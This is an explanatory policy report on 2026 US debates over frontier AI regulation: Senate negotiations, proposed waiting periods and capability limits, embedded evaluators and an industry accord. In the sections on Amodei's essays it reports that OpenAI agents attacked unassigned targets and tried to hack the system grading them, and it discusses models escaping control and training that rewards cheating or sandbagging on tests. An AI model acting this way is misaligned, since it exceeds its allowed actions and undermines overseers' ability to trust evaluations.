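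States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. One aide gave the example of someone using a model to design nuclear or biological weapons. Displacing state law only on weapons would be awkward to apply, because California, New York and Illinois each require a single safety framework that covers weapons, hacking and loss of control together. Courts would have to decide how much of each framework a state could still enforce.

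The senators also described the bill's scope differently. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include hacking and loss of control. The incidents that had alarmed Congress that summer involved models breaking into outside systems, so a bill limited to Cruz's two threats would not have covered them.

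### What a duty of care means

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming other people. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers all have one. California's legislature tried to give AI developers a similar duty in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

Suppose a company finds that its new model refuses requests to attack a power grid in English, but often complies when the user writes in a less common language. If the law requires only that the company test the model, or test it and publish the results, the company can do so and then release the model unchanged. Under a duty of care, it must fix the flaw if a reasonable developer would have done so.

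American judges sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If fixing a flaw in a model would cost $5 million, including the delay, and the flaw has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $2 billion in damage, the expected harm is $20 million, so releasing the model without the fix would be careless. At a 0.1% chance, the expected harm would be only $2 million, and the company could argue that it had acted reasonably. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%, which is the main difficulty with applying this duty to rare disasters.

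Reuters could not find out how the senators would define "reasonable". If they left it undefined, developers would decide what precautions to take and learn only later whether the Commerce Secretary or a court considered them reasonable. But a general duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, and it gets stricter as better safeguards become available. It would also have partly answered ARI's complaint in August that no existing proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate.

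Courts usually apply a duty of care after somebody has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof in advance would help, but a Secretary who wanted to leave the industry alone could choose never to ask for it. The public does not know whether victims could have sued under the new duty.

### Who would run the tests

The senators also disagreed about testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell had posted her concerns about the talks on X on September 9, before the senators had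 introduced a bill.

The Energy Department oversees most of the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. These laboratories have classified computers and specialists whom a civilian testing office would struggle to hire, but CAISI has far more experience with frontier models. The two could divide the work, with CAISI running the process and the laboratories handling questions that require knowledge of weapons secrets.

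### Which companies supported the talks

Among the major developers, OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate negotiations, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic was skeptical, as were some Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself.

OpenAI supported the Senate draft even though its own plan would have denied the government any power to block a release. The draft offered the federal preemption that OpenAI had sought since 2025, and Lehane had just said that the company expected to back bills it would have written differently. Since the blocking power was still under negotiation, OpenAI may also have hoped to narrow it.

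Anthropic's position became less clear in October. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl News report, disagreements with Anthropic put a nearly finished deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power". The phrase probably refers to a standing power to stop models or to seek court orders against them.

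The demand for disclosure fits what Anthropic had asked for all year. The objection to the injunction power is harder to reconcile with its June request that Congress let the government block dangerous models. The two are compatible if Anthropic was objecting to a power without the limits it had proposed, such as a prompt court ruling and a list of specific violations. However, its leaked draft bill set such a high bar for intervention that critics had reason to suspect it wanted a power the government would rarely use. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive over that draft in the same month.

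The Punchbowl account relies on unnamed sources, and people on either side of a failing negotiation have a reason to blame someone else. If it is accurate, it shows how much influence one company had, because the three senators could have introduced their bill over Anthropic's objections but chose to wait.

### How the talks stalled

The negotiators had little time. Cruz had canceled a committee vote planned before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). When Reuters described the draft on September 11, the Senate expected to be in Washington for only three more weeks before the November election, and the House for one.

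President Trump made the negotiations harder on September 14 by saying that existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Thune disagreed that day, saying that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he said that Trump was "not really dug in" against them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had an interest in saying so, since Republican senators would be reluctant to vote for a bill that Trump planned to veto.

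By September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the senators did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. The senators evidently kept talking, since the near-agreement that Punchbowl described came about three weeks later.

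Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also failed to get an AI safety bill through the Senate around this time. A Republican objection blocked it, although two of his other bills passed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if every senator consents, but one objection can stop it.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

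Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already had a stricter bill. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley also sent OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 16 questions about the July attack on Hugging Face and called the test that led to it "reckless", LaCasse reports.

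Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for its tests, which could include code, training data and model weights. The department would test for dangers including loss of control and use of the models as weapons. The department would also present Congress with options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization.

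Developers would have to take part in the program to release a model, but they could release it even if it did badly on the tests. Those that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. OpenAI's plan would likewise make testing compulsory without requiring a good result.

In practice the Energy Department would still have considerable power over timing. A developer would break the law by releasing a model before supplying the requested material, so an official could delay a release by asking for more. OpenAI's plan would prevent this by letting the developer release the model once a deadline had passed.

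Developers' views of the bill have to be inferred mostly from their own proposals. OpenAI wants CAISI to do the testing, and Anthropic wants to begin with private evaluators, so neither asked for an Energy Department program. Both would have good reason to worry about handing over model weights, because a government copy would give thieves another target. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the developer's computers, but it might then have to bring classified test material into a company's building.

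### The coalition letter of September 16

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders while the talks were still going on. They included progressive groups such as Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, set out three minimum demands for any federal law:

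- The government, not AI companies, must be able to set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.
- States must remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones.

The Senate draft clearly did not meet the third demand. It might have met the first, depending on how the senators defined reasonable precautions. If Commerce could write specific requirements, such as a minimum level of security for model weights, the duty of care would have worked much like a government standard. If each company could choose its own precautions and defend them afterward, companies would have been policing themselves, as the signatories feared.

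The letter argues that companies had not been fully transparent about models that escaped control before release, and that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to share. This is a strong argument for compulsory evaluation but a somewhat weaker one for detailed government standards, since officials would have to write them before anyone has reliable tests for loss of control. The letter does not ask for licensing or say what should happen to a model that falls short of the standards.

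### The Senate after the election

Democrats will control the Senate calendar from January and, according to a November 19 letter from Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026), could hold as many as 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Thune and Cruz will therefore still matter, even though Cruz loses his chairmanship. In September Cruz spoke only of a vote in the lame-duck session and made no commitment about 2027.

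John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, addressed his letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside evaluation of models and address cyberattacks and biological threats. He also proposed a select committee on AI. In an earlier interview with Gioino (2026), *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, he compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and airplanes, much as Amodei did in June.

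Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Such a committee would overlap with several existing ones. Commerce oversees CAISI, the Energy Committee oversees most of the national laboratories, and Hawley was planning his OpenAI investigation through a Homeland Security subcommittee. Hickenlooper wrote that the new committee could "complement" the others, which suggests it would investigate and leave legislation to them. Existing chairs could accept that more easily, but the committee could not then send a bill to the Senate floor. If it could write laws, Cantwell would have the most to lose, because she is the top Democrat on Commerce and in line to chair it.

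Van Hollen answered on November 23 with a plan that leaves more to the existing committees. He would strengthen their oversight of AI companies, create a joint committee with the House, and move bipartisan bills that require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The liability proposal goes further than OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans, which would mostly leave existing liability law in place. A joint committee would avoid separate House and Senate investigations of the same incident, but both chambers would have to agree to create it.

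As majority leader in 2023, Schumer sought a bipartisan AI law but did much of the work in private meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* and want the next leader to work in public. The September talks support their view, since companies could comment on a draft that voters could not read. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar did not produce a bill before the election, even though negotiating in private makes it easier for senators to compromise.

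## Requests to slow the development of the most capable models

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for rules on who should test an individual model, what its developer should disclose, and whether anybody could stop its release. Neither plan limited how soon a more capable model could follow. By the end of November both companies wanted limits on progress. Anthropic wanted Congress to write them into law, while OpenAI proposed that developers agree on them.

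### The staff letter of July

The idea had already surfaced at Anthropic. In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

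They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that Washington support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories wanted the means to slow development later, not an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement proposed no speed limit, agency or law, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign. In his own comment, Sutskever warned that pacing development would work only if done internationally and that a bad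 version could make things worse.

The attack also led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

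His second reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The size and timing of that future attack are his guess. He also wrote that incidents less severe than the Hugging Face attack had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

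In 2023, Amodei did not think a pause made sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that current models do show what goes wrong and how to fix it. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reached critical abilities.

His plan had three steps:

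1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
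3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's, while keeping export controls in place.

### How the companies and Washington replied

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. It was easy for the others to support the idea while nobody had proposed a number.

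Officials were much less receptive. Trump considered existing law adequate. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) sums up Washington's reaction as calling the appeal a hoax. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. John Thune wanted guardrails, but his Senate bill dealt with precautions and blocking, not the speed of development, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised no legislation.

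The administration did act on two smaller parts of the plan. Amodei later credited the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Neither measure slows AI development, though a hotline could help the two governments build enough trust to discuss limits.

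### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic carried out its first step in October, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have measured this without access to the company's research, and anyone setting a speed limit would need this kind of figure.

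OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. But OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Dave Karpf doubts that such arrangements can restrain a company. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators inside an AI company have no such backing. Evaluators paid a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there, he says, and the money to match the engineers' pay would come from funders invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that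 collapsed after an accounting fraud.

METR's November finding shows that embedded evaluators can publish something important, but Anthropic had little reason to hide it. A harder test will come when a report would delay a product. Anthropic's promised December 15 proposal on how to pay evaluators and protect their independence may address some of Karpf's objections about money.

### Five principles for a federal law

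On November 30, Amodei (2026) gave an early outline of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first principle would require developers to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents involving it. Anthropic's June framework had asked for a risk report every six months. A company can train a model and use it for AI research well within six months, so the new timing suits the danger better.

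Under the second, testing and auditing, government agencies or organizations they license would have to test frontier models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or its internal training or use, through a "well-defined administrative process". In June Anthropic had asked for the government to have power over deployment, and its October draft bill would have required the Commerce Department to win in court before acting. The new version covers more of a company's activities and seems to let an agency make the initial decision.

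Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls when the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather have the government make those calls than the companies.

Under the third principle, the law would require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators. They would judge both whether a company's safety practices were adequate and whether the company followed them. Such a law would provide the government backing that Karpf found missing, but it would not solve the problem of pay.

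The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a range of activities, from AI models writing code that filters training data, which companies have allowed for years, to models building their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He calls the latter "full RSI", says AI cannot do it yet but may soon, and thinks no company should allow it.

To draw a line between them, he proposes a waiting period. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after finishing it, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished a model on March 1, for example, its researchers would have to keep using the previous one to develop the next generation until at least April 30. They would have that time to study the new model before it was used to develop its successors.

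A developer could try to avoid the rule by making a series of models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The law would also have to stop a competitor from buying access to the new model and using it for AI research during the wait. A company can easily see which tools its own researchers use, but it often can't tell whether a customer's coding project is for AI research.

The last principle, pacing the frontier, would set capability thresholds and bar developers from training or deploying a model that crossed one unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap is cruder but easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, while there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Anthropic's promised statement on pace is due by January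 15.

Amodei also changed his position on state law. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the state frontier laws, but he has since written that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under his terms, complying with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions and reports that Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on AI and chip exports.

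### What Anthropic did without waiting for Congress

Amodei announced several voluntary steps with the essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it immediately. He describes the wait as an experiment and says it may become longer. It is currently less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose.

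Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior research leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

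Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The staff moves might slow capability research more than the pause, since experienced people stop working on it for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, on the same day as Amodei's essay. They argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they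 would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a company uses a new model, whereas OpenAI's limits would cap the model's capability. To enforce those limits, developers would need a shared measure of capability. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

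To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (Models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) For a passage of N words, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the four words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

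Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below 3 on a shared set of passages until they had stronger safeguards. They could check the score during training, before a model was ready for use. Perplexity would also reflect better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model that has learned to use tools and work on a task for days can be far more dangerous than another that predicts text equally well.

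Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to do slightly worse on the test passages while keeping its other skills. He warned that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, such as code that passes its tests. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. It can also teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so the limit could encourage a riskier kind of training.

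These are strong objections to relying on perplexity alone. Pachocki's limits would rely only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Combining perplexity with tests of hacking, research and other practical abilities would make the limits harder to evade, although developers would lose the simplicity of one number.

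### Can one company or one country slow down?

AI developers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains an advantage by continuing, whatever the others do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead writes that tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Anthropic argued in June that if one company paused alone, it would mostly change which company led.

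Its behavior since then suggests that a company can manage small steps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies may also copy one another. OpenAI announced embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did, though it may have had its own reasons. Embedded assessors burden a developer much less than a long delay would, so this example is little evidence of whether competitors would match a delay. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's progress.

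The size of the US lead over China also limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing that lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. The extra year or two he wants would use up all of it unless export controls also slowed China or China agreed to its own limits. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

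The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. This plan gives more weight to the need for time than Amodei's does, but it risks part of the American lead on negotiations that may fail.

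### How anyone would check

Any agreement would need inspectors and rules for what triggers a slowdown, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Large training runs use enormous data centers, so a company would struggle to hide a run from people with access to its computing records. A waiting period is harder to verify because using a model for AI research can look like ordinary programming. Embedded evaluators could check access logs and ask staff which models they used, which is one reason Amodei made evaluators his first step.

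This works much less well across borders, because China is unlikely to let an American nonprofit work inside its leading laboratories. Nolan reports that some experts suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with mutual limits and verification. The July letter asked for work on verification to begin before it was needed, because governments would have little time to invent inspection methods in a crisis.

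### Would competition law allow an agreement?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend it by showing it had a good purpose. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

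Safety might not be an accepted defense even if a court weighed the benefits. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Frontier AI may differ because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

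The antitrust risk depends on how the slowdown is arranged. A company that decides to wait on its own, as Anthropic did, has made no agreement with a competitor. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but one company's bad test result would still hold back another's product. A binding agreement with inspections and penalties would work best, but it would also give a plaintiff the clearest evidence of a conspiracy.

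OpenAI's proposal is therefore more exposed to antitrust law than Amodei's, since an agreement not to build models above a certain capability looks a lot like a limit on output. If Congress imposed the limits, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies would be following the law. Without such a law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on safety agreements. Congress could also create a narrow exemption, like the one for sharing information about cyber threats, as an article in Lawfare suggests.

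### How much time the first steps would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later training run will benefit from what they learn. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

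Waiting periods delay development more because they apply to each new generation of AI systems. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence.

| | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later |
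| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Repeated waits add up to months instead of years because researchers keep using their best approved model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also make the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All of these estimates are very uncertain, and because they come from one model of AI progress, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

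A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A fourteen-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. By any of these estimates, the steps with a specified delay fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. To get that much time, an agency would have to make the waits much longer, or the capability thresholds would have to cause most of the delay.

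### Who should set the pace

Karpf's main objection is that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. He argues that letting companies shape their own rules is a mistake even if their leaders mean well, because the companies can revise their proposals whenever the rules get in their way. He would rather existing agencies act, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

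Karpf's objection to the September essay applies well to its second step, in which companies would help set the limits on their own progress. It also applies to OpenAI's November plan. Liability alone would not control the pace of development, since companies pay only after someone is harmed. No existing agency has clear authority to limit how fast companies develop AI.

Part 2 partly answers the objection, because an agency could block training and lengthen the waiting period without a company's consent. But officials would still depend on developers for most of the evidence about how quickly AI was improving itself. To set the pace independently, the agency would need its own technical staff and a legal right to access the companies' internal research data.

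## Where other companies and investors stand, and the charge of self-interest

Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have mostly told Washington what not to do. The main exception is Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body that could eventually keep a frontier model off the US market until the model passed a test. OpenAI and Anthropic published more detailed plans, but neither asked for a test that every frontier model must pass.

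### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and fines them. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

The AI version would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for help with hacking and biological weapons, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would consult the developers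 when writing its first tests, and later build secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Once the tests proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

The voluntary stage closely resembles Trump's June order. The mandatory stage would effectively be licensing. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, it would presumably keep a model off the market after an inconclusive test result. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory, so the voluntary stage could last for years.

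Besides a statute, the mandatory stage would probably need a government agency to review the body's decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organization can use without government supervision. A private body that could keep a model off the market would face the same challenge.

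Industry funding could pay salaries high enough to compete with the developers', which would address one of Dave Karpf's complaints about embedded evaluators, but it would also make the body dependent on the companies it judged. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority of the board, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives.

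Hassabis told Axios that the administration's response had been "very positive" and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. He called the June action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". But he published the plan as a personal essay, so it is weaker evidence of what Google's lobbyists want. In Massachusetts, Google reportedly sided with OpenAI against the version of the bill that required repeated independent testing.

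### What Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have asked for

Microsoft's clearest request concerns open-weight models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organized the July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

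Meta has favored self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, drafted the voluntary accord that Trump and several AI executives signed in September, and has distanced the company from calls for a slowdown.

Nvidia wants Washington to leave open-weight models alone and has lobbied against tighter limits on chip sales to China.

xAI appears to have made no specific request for a federal frontier law. It went to court against Colorado's AI law in April. Its owner, SpaceX, signed the open-weights letter, and Elon Musk signed the September accord. These actions suggest that Musk prefers light regulation, which fits awkwardly with his favorable reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

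### The White House meeting of September 29

The accord began with a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support before the executives had lunch with Trump on September 29.

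*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
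2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 in one respect, because outsiders would examine a company's controls as well as its models. But it has no penalties or timeline. The board committee is also limited by the strength of the board itself. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who oversee him.

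Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, while Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Altman did not sign, but he said on CNBC the same day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

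Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would serve on a committee to oversee it. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reported.

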